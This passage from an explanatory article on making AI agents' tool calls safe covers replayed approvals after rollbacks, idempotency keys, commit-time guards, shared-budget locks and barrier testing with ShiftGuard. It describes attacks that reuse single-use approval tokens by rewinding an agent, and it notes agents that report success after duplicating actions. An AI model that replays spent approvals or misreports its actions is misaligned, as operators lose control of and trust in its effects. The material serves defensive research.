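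- If the purpose differs, for example because the recipient has changed, the proxy blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, the proxy warns the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence when they published the design, so their experiments provide evidence for the attack but not for the defence. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be misled by an attacker's wording. It might also suppress a second $500 payment that the user wanted. Because the comparison runs only after a restore, it would not stop the ordinary timeout retry in our first example.

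### Approvals presented again

An agent can reuse a permission in the same way that it can repeat a payment. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent to delete the data of Alice, a customer who has requested the deletion under European privacy law. A manager approves, and the agent receives a token that is valid for one deletion. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the point just after it received the token and tells it to delete Bob's data instead.

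A server that checks only a token's cryptographic signature will accept the token a second time, because the signature is still valid. Both attempts to reuse a token on such a server succeeded. A server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt.

The same weakness exists in widely used software. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined how ten agent frameworks handle approvals, running nine of them with a stand-in for the model. In five (OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google's Agent Development Kit, Agno and Pydantic AI), an approval worked only once in normal use. But when they rolled the task back and resumed it, the same approval let the action run a second time, because the rollback had replaced the state that recorded the approval as used. Optional approval steps in CrewAI and AutoGen passed the test by requiring a new approval for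 every call.

To prevent replays, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up that sits between the agent and its tools. It turns each call into a standard description of its effect, covering the tool, all the arguments, the recipients and the session. The user reads this description on a phone and signs a fingerprint of it. When the agent asks to proceed, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the call it has stored. If the agent's request contains different arguments, the gateway rejects it. The gateway keeps the mark in its own records, so rewinding the agent can't erase it.

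Kodathala and colleagues scripted a fully compromised agent that reused an approval to try to run an $80 payment twice. This succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session, and never against the gateway. Another script presented an approval from one session in a different session. The signed description includes the session, so the approval does not match a call from any other session. These results mostly confirm that the design works as intended. A formal proof supports them. Removing the step that marks approvals as used broke the single-use guarantee, while the other properties still held.

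Marking an approval as used leaves the problem of the lost reply. If the payment fails after the gateway has used up the approval, the user presumably has to approve it again. If the gateway gave the approval back after every timeout, the agent could pay twice. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, deal with this by treating a permission as a small budget of uses, normally one for a payment:

1. Before sending the call, a monitor checks the tool, its arguments and the number of uses left, and reserves one use in the same step, so that two simultaneous calls can't share the last one.
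2. If a trusted receipt shows that the action took effect, the reserved use is spent.
3. If the monitor can verify that the action did not take effect, the use becomes available again.
4. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until the monitor can establish what happened.

A completed payment uses up its permission, so that permission can't authorize an identical request, even one with a new reference number. An unclear outcome delays the task but doesn't permit a second payment.

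Li and colleagues tested the rule on proposed calls that included deliberate attempts to reuse spent permissions. With ToolFence's other checks but no limit on uses, the monitor admitted 45.24% of unauthorised calls in a set of banking tasks. Adding the limit cut this to 5.95%. In a second set, the rate fell from 39.80% to zero. The monitor refused no legitimate calls in either set. Much of the improvement follows from the choice of test cases, since a limit of one use always stops a second. The remaining errors in the banking set came from a task in which the user's request named the attacker's account.

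Counting uses would not catch a permission that an administrator withdraws before the action takes effect, because that permission is still unused.

### What the server has to remember

The bank in Bob's case stored reference numbers, which the agent could change. The payee, the amount and the reason for the payment stayed the same. A server that also stores these details can detect that the second transfer is a repeat, even if its reference number is different.

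One way to do this is for the tool to compute the key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which each tool specifies which input fields make up its key. If the same key comes up again within a set period, 24 hours by default, the tool returns the first result instead of acting again.

The fields in the key determine which mistakes remain. If the key includes a free-text note, an agent that rewords the note when it retries gets a new key and pays twice. If it includes only the payee and the amount, the tool suppresses a genuine second $500 payment on the same day and reports it as successful. An invoice number works better, because a company normally pays each invoice once.

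Including the time in the key can also let the same action run twice. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues build their key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. With ten-minute intervals, for example, attempts at 10:09 and 10:11 would have different keys. Their wrapper uses the same key for all its own retries, but an agent that repeats the call after a restore could do so in the next interval and get a different key.

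Since no set of fields is perfect, a server can store both the client's key and the intended effect, and compare each new request with both:

| Key | Intended effect | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Return the stored result |
| Same | Different | Refuse the request |
| New | Same | Hold the request and ask whether a second action is intended |
| New | Different | Treat it as a new action |

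The third row covers Bob's second transfer. Someone other than the agent should confirm whether it has already paid, since a restored agent would sincerely report that it has not.

The record also needs a status: in progress, completed, not carried out or unknown. The server should create the record before it acts. Otherwise, a retry could arrive while the first request is still running, and the server would have no record to match it against. If an approval authorised the action, the record should identify that approval so that it can't be reused for another action.

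Finally, the record has to outlast any checkpoint the host might use to restore the agent. If the record expires after 24 hours, a host that restores a two-day-old checkpoint can still cause a second payment. Restoring the server's own data can have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored the database from a snapshot. The snapshot predated the token's use, so the restored server had no record of that use.

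## How a server can recheck state before it acts

A record of past requests stops a server from making the same payment twice, but it doesn't show whether an action is still right. For that, the server has to look at the authoritative state when the action takes effect. It can look and still get this wrong, if it checks and writes in separate steps:

```sql
SELECT validation FROM snapshots WHERE id = 'sales';
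-- the program goes on only if the answer is PASSED
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true WHERE id = 'sales';
```

The program reads the record, compares the answer in its own code and then writes unconditionally. If validation fails between the read and the write, the database still applies the update because the write statement does not check validation. This gap may last less than a millisecond, but an attacker can still exploit it, as with fused tools. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, the source of our snapshot example, Zheng and colleagues forced a change into the gap and found that checking first was no safer than not checking.

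### Putting the check inside the write

A commit guard is a check made at the moment an action takes effect, which can still refuse it. In SQL, the server adds a condition to the update itself:

```sql
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'sales' AND <guard condition>;
```

The database tests the condition and changes the row in one step, so no other write to that row can happen in between. If the condition is false, the update changes no rows. This isn't an error in SQL, so the server has to check the number of changed rows and report a refusal if it is zero. Otherwise the agent will treat the promotion as done.

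The guard's condition determines which changes it reacts to. In the table, the agent has read version 17 of a validated snapshot, and one of three things happens before its promotion call arrives.

| Guard | Condition | Validation fails, version 18 | Audit note added, version 18 | Telemetry written, version 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global counter | `(SELECT value FROM change_counter) = 5012` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
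| Version guard | `version = 17` | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| Predicate guard | `validation = 'PASSED' AND promoted = false AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND integrity = 'OK'` | Refuses | Allows | Allows |

The global counter goes up with every write anywhere in the system, and it stood at 5012 when the agent read the record. The version guard checks only whether the record in the snapshot has changed. The predicate guard rechecks the facts that make the promotion safe, without using the global counter or the record's version.

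A failed validation changes the counter, the version and one of the required facts, so every guard blocks the promotion. The audit note also moves the record to version 18, but the snapshot is as fit for promotion as before. The version guard still blocks the promotion because it can only compare version numbers. This is a benign block, a refusal of an action that would have been safe. The telemetry (routine measurements, such as query times) goes into another table and leaves the record at version 17, so only the global counter blocks the promotion.

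In a busy system, a server that checks a global counter would therefore refuse nearly every action. It can also miss changes, because some writes don't raise the counter. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, adding an entry to a table of references and changing a quota both left the counter unchanged.

These guards are much older than AI agents. In 1981, Kung and Robinson described optimistic concurrency control, in which a transaction runs without locks and the database checks, before the transaction commits, whether anything the transaction read has changed. Zheng and colleagues trace the same idea through the web's If-Match header and the condition expressions of Amazon's DynamoDB database. With If-Match, a client sends back the tag of the version it read, and the server refuses the change if the tag is out of date. DynamoDB's conditions can test a version number or any other field of the record,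 so they can serve as either a version guard or a predicate guard.

A predicate guard works only if its list of facts is complete. Suppose a colleague promotes a newer snapshot of the same data after the agent reads the old snapshot's record. The four facts in the table are still true of the old snapshot, so the predicate guard lets the agent promote it over the newer one. A version guard would catch this if the colleague's promotion also changed the old snapshot's record.

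The list should also cover what the agent worked out for itself. If a colleague re-imports the data and the new import passes validation, the predicate still holds, even though the agent compared row counts for the old data. Adding the import's identifier to the condition would fix that. Zheng and colleagues consider a version guard a useful baseline and recommend predicates where changes are common and the decision depends on a few facts. A builder who can't yet list those facts confidently should probably start with the version guard and accept some unnecessary blocks.

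### Transactions and row locks

The server can keep its separate read and write if it puts both in a serializable transaction, where the database guarantees a result that could have come from running the transactions one at a time. The server reads the record, checks the facts in its own code and writes. If someone else has changed the record since that read, PostgreSQL cancels the transaction with an error, and the server runs it again from the start. The second run refuses to promote the snapshot if the change was a failed validation, but promotes it if the change was an audit note. Telemetry updates cause no conflict because the transaction never reads them.

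A row lock avoids the second run by making other writers wait. The server reads the record with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, which locks the row until the transaction ends. If a validation failure is written before the lock, the server reads it and refuses to promote the snapshot. A later failure can't be written until the promotion is complete. The snapshot was then valid when the server promoted it but has since failed validation, and the company needs another process to handle it. No guard prevents this, because a fact can always change just after the action.

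On a local PostgreSQL server, Zheng and colleagues measured median times of 0.10 milliseconds for the version guard, 0.19 for the predicate guard, 0.52 for the row lock and 0.68 for the serializable transaction. A model takes seconds to choose a call, so speed is a poor reason to prefer one method over another.

Neither a transaction nor a row lock covers the time between the agent's read and its promotion call. The transaction starts when the promotion call arrives, eight calls after the agent read the record. If the server opened it at the first call instead, colleagues could be locked out of the record for a minute, or for hours if a manager has to approve. So the server's code still has to check the facts that the promotion depends on. A serializable transaction that sets `promoted = true` without reading the validation status would promote the record even if that status had changed since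 the agent read it.

### Where the expected version comes from

A version guard needs the version number the agent read. The easiest design is to have the model supply that number as a tool argument, but models don't always copy it correctly. Suppose the model reads version 17 but writes 18. If a failed validation then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion.

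This happened in Zheng and colleagues' tests of small open models. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version from the one it had been shown, while the Qwen and Gemma models rarely did. Some unsafe writes got past the guard when it relied on version numbers supplied by the models, but none did when the host, the program running the agent, had recorded the version itself. Larger models may copy more reliably, but the host can avoid depending on that by saving the version from the server's reply and adding it to the promotion call after the model has written the other arguments.

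The host also has to save the version the decision was based on, which may not be the latest one it has seen. This matters when one agent hands work to another. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planner that writes a shipping plan from version 3 of a customer's requirement. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent loads the latest plan and requirement, follows the plan and ships the order. A version guard that checked for the version the second agent read would pass, because the requirement is still at version 4.

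The PlanFence system has the application tag each plan with the identifiers of the records used to make it. Before a protected action, PlanFence uses these identifiers to request the current version of each record from its owner. If anything has changed, it allows one new plan, and it blocks the action if that plan is also out of date. In 30 live runs with a revision after planning, an agent that only kept its memory fresh acted on the old plan every time, while all 30 runs with PlanFence ended correctly. The model doesn't have to report which records it relied on, because the application tracks which ones it supplied. But PlanFence checks before the action and not as part of it, so a record can still change in the short gap after the last owner replies, and the server still needs its own guard.

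*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that compares a model's stated purpose, target and policy basis for an action with facts that the server holds. A contradiction can block a call, but nothing the model says can permit one. If a person approves a draft, the gateway must reload the current facts before executing it, but Zhu and Wang tested only the creation of drafts.

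### Rechecking only what a change affects

A version guard can also trigger a closer check. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a version conflict, in which a record has changed, from a decision conflict, in which the change removes a reason for the pending action. In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund for a defective item when the refund limit is £100, then waits for approval.

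| Change during the wait | What should happen to the refund |
|---|---|
| Customer's display name changes | Update the name and go ahead |
| Limit falls to £90 | Go ahead |
| Record now says the item was not defective | Send the agent back to replan |
| Limit falls to £50 | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block |

The program ATR stores each fact that the agent read, the conditions that justify the action, and links between each fact and the conditions that depend on it. When a fact changes, ATR tests only the conditions linked to it. It then gives the database the versions it has just checked, and the database rejects the write if they have changed again.

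In tests with saved and resumed tasks, ATR evaluated an average of 0.6 conditions per change, while a full recheck evaluated six. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9.3 microseconds and a full recheck took about 2,600. The difference hardly matters for our snapshot of four facts, but it could matter for an agent that has read thousands of records.

ATR gave the right answer in all 210,000 runs of the main test, but the runs repeat only 15 cases, and the developers' own rules defined both the conditions and the correct answers. A more informative test randomly removed the link between a critical fact and the action. With 10% of the links missing, ATR allowed about 10% of the unsafe actions, so nothing else in the system made up for a missing link. When it is unclear which facts a decision used, Lyu and colleagues suggest linking all of them and accepting some unnecessary checks.

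### Conditions that depend on other tables

A condition on one row does not protect facts stored elsewhere. Suppose an agent may delete a file only if no job refers to it, and the references are in a separate table. The obvious solution is to add `NOT EXISTS (SELECT ... FROM refs ...)` to the deletion. It catches any reference that is already in the table, but it can miss one that is arriving:

1. Another program locks the file's row and inserts a new reference, without committing it yet.
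2. The deletion starts. Its view of the references table doesn't include the new entry, and it waits for the lock.
3. The other program commits and releases the lock.
4. The deletion goes ahead on the basis of its earlier view.

Zheng and colleagues ran this sequence 100 times under PostgreSQL's "read committed" setting, and the file was deleted every time despite the new reference. They then changed the deletion to lock the file's row and then check for references in a new statement. This prevented all 100 wrong deletions and added about 0.2 milliseconds. The fix works only if every program that adds references takes the same lock.

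Two actions can conflict even if they don't write to any of the same data. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent nine of its ten daily credits. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit, from different accounts. Both requests are checked while the total spent is still nine, so both are allowed, and the team ends up spending eleven. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization. A version guard on each account would not prevent it, because neither account changed between its check and its transfer.

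The MasuGate prototype requires each policy to declare the shared facts it reads and each action to declare the facts it changes. The server turns these into named locks, such as "team-budget:research", and holds them from the policy check until the action commits. Transfers by other teams use other locks and can run at the same time. In a test with 256 simultaneous transfers and room in the budget for 50, MasuGate allowed exactly 50. The policy engine Cedar, which received the spending figure with each request, allowed about 81. A single lock for the whole system was just as safe as MasuGate, but when each operation took 10 milliseconds, it handled 53 operations a second, compared with 86 for MasuGate.

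When an action depends on facts held by different services, the database that carries it out has to check a version from each. In one of Lyu and colleagues' tests, the refund limit changed in a separate policy record just after ATR had approved the refund. The refund went through in all 100 repetitions when the write checked only the order's version, but was refused in all 100 when the write also checked the policy's version.

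Shared limits are harder to handle when a request must wait for a person's approval. In Peng and Wu's main test, when MasuGate rechecked the budget only after a manager had approved, it stayed within the limit but lost every waiting approval, because a competing transfer had already used the money. Reserving the money at the time of the request preserved every approval, but competing requests then had to wait or be refused.

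### Checking permission where the action takes effect

The data and the permission to act on it often belong to different services. Suppose the manager approves our promotion and withdraws the approval a minute later. The snapshot is still at version 17, so a version guard and an If-Match check both pass. A predicate guard catches the withdrawal only if it checks the approval.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found five security flaws, now fixed, in the agent products Cursor and OpenClaw. In each, an approval stayed valid after a change to what the user had approved or to the policy behind the approval. In one case, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

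Santos-Grueiro's remedy, published in July 2026, is commit-time authorization. At the moment of the action, the service must hold one complete justification for it:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts that it depended on are still true.
- Any steps that had to come first are finished.
- The request matches the action approved, including its target and contents.
- Nobody has cancelled the branch of the task that the request comes from.

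A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and is still in force. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a manager issues approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. If the server checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval covers version 8, both checks pass, even though no valid approval covers the current version.

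If one service holds both the approvals and the data, it can check both in the same transaction as the write. If two services hold them, the approval service can issue a reservation, which is a short-lived permission for one exact action on one version of the record. The data service then checks the reservation and uses it up in the same transaction as the write. Santos-Grueiro tested this with requests to change a ticket that stayed at version 7 while its approval changed.

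| Check before the change | Approval replaced before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| If-Match on the ticket | Applied without permission | Applied without permission |
| Client rereads both services | Refused | Applied without permission |
| Reservation used up with the write | Refused | Refused |

Each result was the same in all 15 runs, as expected, because the model had already prepared its request and the outcome depended only on the check. The reservation also let a change through when a second, valid approval covered it.

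If the manager withdraws an approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires. A short lifetime limits this risk but can cause needless refusals. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost no reservations with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds were used in time, because the client typically took 342 milliseconds to send them on. When each worker had its own client program, over 95% of these reservations succeeded if the workers were changing different records.

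Santos-Grueiro also had coding agents fix a bug and publish the result. The agents read that they had permission to publish to the production system, and that permission was then withdrawn. A publishing service that checked only the state of the code repository accepted all 12 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A service that also checked permission in the same step accepted none in 12 runs. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a staging system for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested. So an agent can still continue the task after a refusal if it has an authorized alternative.

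### Locks and snapshots for agents that share data

A commit guard refuses an action after the agent has done the work. The host could prevent the conflict earlier by locking the data before the agent starts reasoning. Khan (June 2026) compared this locking with snapshot isolation in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*.

Under locking, an agent had to lock the data before reading it, and the runtime dropped the operation if another agent held the lock. Under snapshot isolation, each agent worked from the values it had read at the start, and the runtime cancelled its write if any of those values had changed. This is stricter than the usual database version, which checks only for conflicting writes. Khan ran 100 sessions of each combination with GPT-4o and counted the sessions in which an agent made a write based on outdated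 data.

| Task | No protection | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer change one document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent plans, then another carries out the plan | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three agents handle a support ticket in turn | 33% | 0% | 3% |

Khan designed the document task so that the agents' changes always conflicted. Both methods prevented the stale write by discarding the reviewer's change in every session, so zero stale writes does not mean that the agents completed the task.

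The remaining 3% came from agents that read without writing. One agent wrote the ticket, a second read it and passed on its conclusions, and the first then rewrote the ticket. The second agent had written nothing, so the runtime had nothing to check. To prevent this, the runtime also has to validate read-only steps that other agents rely on.

Snapshot isolation used about as many tokens as no protection in most comparisons, though a more sensitive paired test showed an increase of about 8% on one task. Locking raised token use on the ticket task by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are older models, and Khan warns against comparing the two figures.

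Snapshot isolation loses its advantage as conflicts become more common, because each cancelled write wastes roughly one full model response. In another test with GPT-4o-mini, token use rose by about 1.08 times the share of writes cancelled, so cancelling half of them would add about 54%. Locking added almost no tokens in that test but made agents wait. Locking therefore suits data that agents constantly compete for, while snapshot isolation or a commit guard suits data where conflicts are rare.

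A lock that an agent holds while thinking also needs a time limit, or a crashed agent would block everyone else. An agent may still try to write after its lock expires, so the server needs a version guard even with locks.

### Actions that no guard can protect

A guard works only if the system that carries out the action can test the facts in the same step. A mail server doesn't check the company's database before it delivers a message, and nothing can recall the message afterwards. The company can guard the step that marks an email as ready to send, because that step writes to the company's own database, but the facts may still change before the mail server delivers the email.

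The same limit applies to any outside service that accepts only unconditional writes. If a supplier's system doesn't let an order specify an expected price or version, the agent's host can reread the price just before ordering. This leaves less time for the price to change, but it can still change before the order goes through. A lock on the company's side can stop its own agents from interfering with each other, but it can't stop the supplier or its other customers from making changes. Peng and Wu argue that if a service can't support the guarantee, the operator should either not deploy the agent there or disclose that the guarantee is weaker. Lyu and colleagues would block the action if it is irreversible and depends on a fact that the target system can't check.

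Guards can also fail when a program such as an administrator's script writes directly to the database, bypassing any locks the tool server keeps. A predicate guard still detects the change because it reads the current row, but a version guard misses it if the script changes the record and leaves the version number at 17. It is therefore safer to have the database raise the version number on every write than to rely on each program to do it.

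## How to test whether a server rechecks state

A server that never rechecks state works correctly as long as nothing changes during a task, so ordinary use may not reveal the flaw for months. Reading the code helps, but a guard can look right and still leave out a fact or run one statement too early. A test has to make the change itself, when it is most likely to expose the flaw, and then check what the server stored.

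### The procedure

To test the server in our snapshot example, a tester needs a copy of the system with invented data, a script that can send tool calls without a model, and write access to the database. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the proposed action. The script reads the snapshot at version 17, prepares the promotion call with all its arguments, and sends exactly the same call in every trial.
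2. Choose a pair of changes, one that makes the promotion unsafe and one that doesn't.
3. Make one of the changes inside the check-use gap.
4. Read the stored result from the database.
5. Count unsafe effects, benign blocks and safe completions separately.

The two changes in a pair should differ only in whether they matter to the action. One trial could set the snapshot's validation to "FAILED" and the other could add an audit note, and both would raise the record to version 18. Without the audit-note trial, a server that refused every call would get a perfect score. The tester should also send the call with no change, because a refusal there means the server or the test is broken.

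The stored result is more reliable evidence than the agent's report, because agents in Li's retry tests usually reported success even after duplicating an action. The server's reply can also be wrong if the server reports success for an update that changed no rows.

A final record that shows a snapshot as both promoted and unvalidated is evidence of a fault only if validation failed before the promotion. ShiftGuard, the test system that Zheng and colleagues built for *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, determines the order with a database trigger that logs each write's author and the row before and after it. The promotion was unsafe if it overwrote a row that had already failed validation.

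In step 5, an effect counts as unsafe if any fact the action depended on was false when the action took effect, and as a safe completion if all those facts were true.

A single score can give the same result for very different servers. In a test with 100 harmful changes and 100 harmless ones, a server that refuses everything and a server that allows everything both respond correctly half the time.

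### Getting the change into the gap

The promotion has two gaps in which the record can change. The long one runs from the agent's read to the arrival of its call, and a tester can hit it by changing the record before sending the call. This exposes a server that doesn't check the record at all. A server that checks the record and then writes unconditionally will pass, because its check comes after the change, but it is still vulnerable in the second gap, between its own check and its write.

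A barrier test makes a competing change at a fixed point in the server's work instead of waiting for one to happen by chance. In ShiftGuard, a second program makes the change between the server's read and its write, or just before the write if a single statement both checks and writes.

A tester who can't add such a pause to the server's code can often create one with a database lock. On PostgreSQL with its default settings, the tester starts the harmful change without committing it:

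```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE snapshots SET validation = 'FAILED', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'sales';
-- send the promotion call, and wait until the server is blocked
COMMIT;
```

The tester's uncommitted change locks the row against other writers, but an ordinary read still returns the old value. A read-then-write server therefore reads "PASSED", tries to write and has to wait. When the tester commits, the server's write goes ahead and promotes an unvalidated snapshot. If the server's update has a predicate or version guard, PostgreSQL rechecks the condition against the new row and changes nothing. If the server locks the row before reading it, the read waits for the commit and then returns "FAILED".

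PostgreSQL's `pg_stat_activity` view shows when the server's session is waiting for the lock. If the server replies without ever waiting, the change did not fall in the gap and the trial doesn't count. To test a fact in another table, such as a new reference to a file that the agent wants to delete, the tester uses a transaction that adds the reference and also locks the file's row.

### What ShiftGuard found

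Zheng and colleagues released ShiftGuard as a simulator in September 2026 and added tests on a real PostgreSQL database in a later version. ShiftGuard covers sixteen operations on jobs, data pipelines, storage and user accounts, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting a role.

Each operation can go wrong in five ways. The agent may have read an old value, or an earlier attempt may have worked without being visible yet. A request may have timed out after taking effect, or only part of an action may have happened. Finally, someone may have changed the data or the permission in the meantime. Each problem has a harmful and a harmless version, which makes 11 conditions including one with no problem.

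Running each combination 20 times gave 16 × 11 × 20 = 3,520 scripted calls for each type of check. A harmful change preceded the write in 1,600 of those calls, a harmless change in another 1,600, and no change in 320.

| Check on the server | Unsafe writes (of all 3,520 calls) | Benign blocks (of 1,600 harmless changes) | Safe completions (of all 3,520 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
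| Read, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global counter | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard, version held by the host | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |
| Permission checked outside the transaction | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 45.5% is the 1,600 harmful changes divided by 3,520 calls, because the server failed on every harmful change with either no check or a read-then-write check. It does not estimate how often such servers fail in normal use. The 80% is the share of calls with harmless changes that the version guard blocked. It blocked all 1,280 calls where the change raised the record's version and none of the 320 where the change only wrote telemetry elsewhere. Both figures depend on the mix of test cases, so testers should report results for each kind of change separately.

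In the last row, the server checked permission with a separate service and then wrote to the database under a guard that no longer included the permission. It made 320 unsafe writes, in each case because someone withdrew permission between the check and the write. A test that changed only the snapshot's own data would have missed all of them.

Safe completions need careful interpretation because ShiftGuard counts any valid final outcome as one, even if another program produced it. As a result, the predicate guard scored higher than a server with no check, even though it refused all 1,600 calls that followed a harmful change. For example, if an agent asks to restart a job that someone else has just restarted, the guard refuses the call, but the trial counts as a success because the job is running. About 700 trials counted as successes in this way.

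A stricter count would include only the 1,920 calls that were still safe when they reached the server. The predicate guard completed all of these, the version guard 640 and the global counter 320.

The row lock's 89.8% isn't directly comparable with the other figures either. The lock made the competing program wait. After 250 milliseconds, it stopped waiting and made its change once the agent's write was complete. The lock worked as intended, but these trials never tested the server on a harmful change that came before its check. ShiftGuard records such trials as having missed the gap, and any barrier test needs a similar record.

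### Scripts, saved calls and live agents

A scripted call sends the server the right action for the state the agent had seen, so if an unsafe write follows, the tester knows the server allowed it. A live agent may reread the record just before writing, choose a different action or give up, and a server that doesn't recheck state would then look safe.

This happened to some extent in Zheng and colleagues' tests with small open models. When the server had no check, calls from Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B led to unsafe effects in 41.7% of cases. With an equally unprotected server, the figure for Phi-4-mini was 34.6%, in part because the model declined to act in 14.8% of cases.

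A stronger model can make the flaw harder to detect. In the insurance task from Kadu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 always looked up the policy again, so anyone who tested the application only with that model would have missed the flaw.

But real models sometimes supply the wrong version number, and a script may never make that mistake. ShiftGuard's scripted calls always included the version that the agent would have seen, so a version guard that relied on the caller's number had no unsafe writes in 3,520 calls.

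To test for this without the unpredictability of a live agent, Zheng and colleagues saved 3,456 proposed calls, 1,152 each from Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, and replayed the same calls against every type of check. The version guard that relied on the version number supplied by the model now allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases. All of them came from Phi-4-mini, which had a rate of 14.7%. The guard allowed no unsafe writes when it used the version the host had recorded.

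Saving the calls matters because a model may not repeat them. The team reran the models on different hardware with the same weights and random seeds. Phi-4-mini chose the same action 96% of the time but gave the same version number only 61% of the time. In a separate set of calls from Llama-3.2-3B, the unsafe rate for the guard that trusted the version number the model gave rose from 14.8% to 31.7% between the two runs. Anyone comparing two guards with fresh model calls for each could mistake such a difference for an effect of the guard.

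A sensible order is to start with scripted calls, which show whether the server's check works, then replay saved calls from the models that will use the server, and finally run a live test. Only the live test can show what the agent does after the server refuses a call.

### Why random timing hides the flaw

ShiftGuard can also run without controlling the timing, as an ordinary load test would. In this mode, either 1, 4 or 16 programs each changed records about 20 times a second, while four simulated agents waited 0.05 or 0.3 seconds between reading a record and acting on it. Zheng and colleagues also varied the share of harmless changes, which gave 24 settings with 400 attempts each.

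The read-then-write check had failed on every harmful change in the barrier test, but under random timing it produced only one unsafe write in 9,600 attempts. Even in the setting where that write occurred, the check failed once in 400 attempts (0.2% in the paper), which most test reports would count as a pass.

The reason is that the gap between the check and the write is so short. In one of the busiest settings, a change landed during the agent's 0.3-second wait in 78% of attempts. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance that one lands within 0.3 milliseconds, the typical time for the whole check and write, is about 0.15%. The check caught the changes that arrived during the long wait, and almost none arrived in the short gap after it. An attacker who can time a write or repeat it many times has a better chance of hitting that gap.

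A server that doesn't recheck state can still pass a test if the state rarely changes during the wait. In one setting, a single program made changes, 70% of them harmless, and the wait was 0.05 seconds. Direct writes caused no unsafe effects in 400 attempts, but a change landed during the wait in only one of them. In the busiest setting, where most changes were harmful, the same server made unsafe writes in 66% of attempts.

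Random timing is still useful for measuring how often a working guard blocks actions that would have been safe. With 16 programs and a 0.3-second wait, the version guard's benign blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. The match with the earlier 45.5% is a coincidence. At the 70% setting, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the predicate guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the global counter. A company could estimate its own figures by replaying the writes from a normal working day.

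### What zero failures can support

Suppose a server passes n independent trials without a failure. The true failure rate p could still be above zero, and the standard 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n clean trials would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
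|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A server that fails about one time in seven could still pass twenty trials in a row. A hundred clean trials lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 3%, which may be good enough for accidents but not for an attacker who can try again. At 3% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts.

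n has to be the number of trials in which a harmful change reached the gap. In the quiet setting above, a change reached the gap in only one of the 400 clean attempts, so the bound is 95% at best, rather than the 0.75% that counting all 400 would give. The true failure rate of that server was 100%.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the cases that matter. Barrier trials with scripted calls are mostly repetitions. ShiftGuard's 1,600 harmful changes, for example, are 80 combinations of operation and problem, each repeated 20 times. If the server follows the same path each time, repeating a combination adds little information. Repetition is useful where the outcome depends on timing or on a model's output. Otherwise, a tester will learn more from a new kind of change than from many more runs of an old one.

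No number of clean trials covers a hazard that the test leaves out. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the predicate guard's conditions did not mention:

- A new reference appears to a file that the agent is about to delete.
- An approval expires before the agent grants a role.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot of the same data.
- Another program starts replacing a credential that the agent is about to replace.
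- A shared allowance runs out before the agent adds workers to a job.

The predicate guard had allowed no unsafe writes in the main test, but it let through all five of these actions, in 20 trials each. The version guard and the global counter caught three of the five but missed the new reference and the used-up allowance, because neither changed the version number or the counter.

The test cases should therefore come from the company's rules, not the guard's code. Someone who knows when a snapshot may be promoted, but hasn't read the SQL, is a good person to write them. The list of hazards should also be final before anyone starts repairing the guard, as it was in this study. Otherwise testers may be tempted to test only what the repair covers.

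ShiftGuard only partly meets this standard. It judges outcomes with a separate table of requirements, but the same team developed both the table and the guards for the same tasks, so an oversight could affect both. All the database tests ran on local PostgreSQL servers with artificial workloads, and the saved proposals came from small models. The results are good evidence of how these types of check behave, but they can't show how many real tool servers use each type.

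### Checking the test itself

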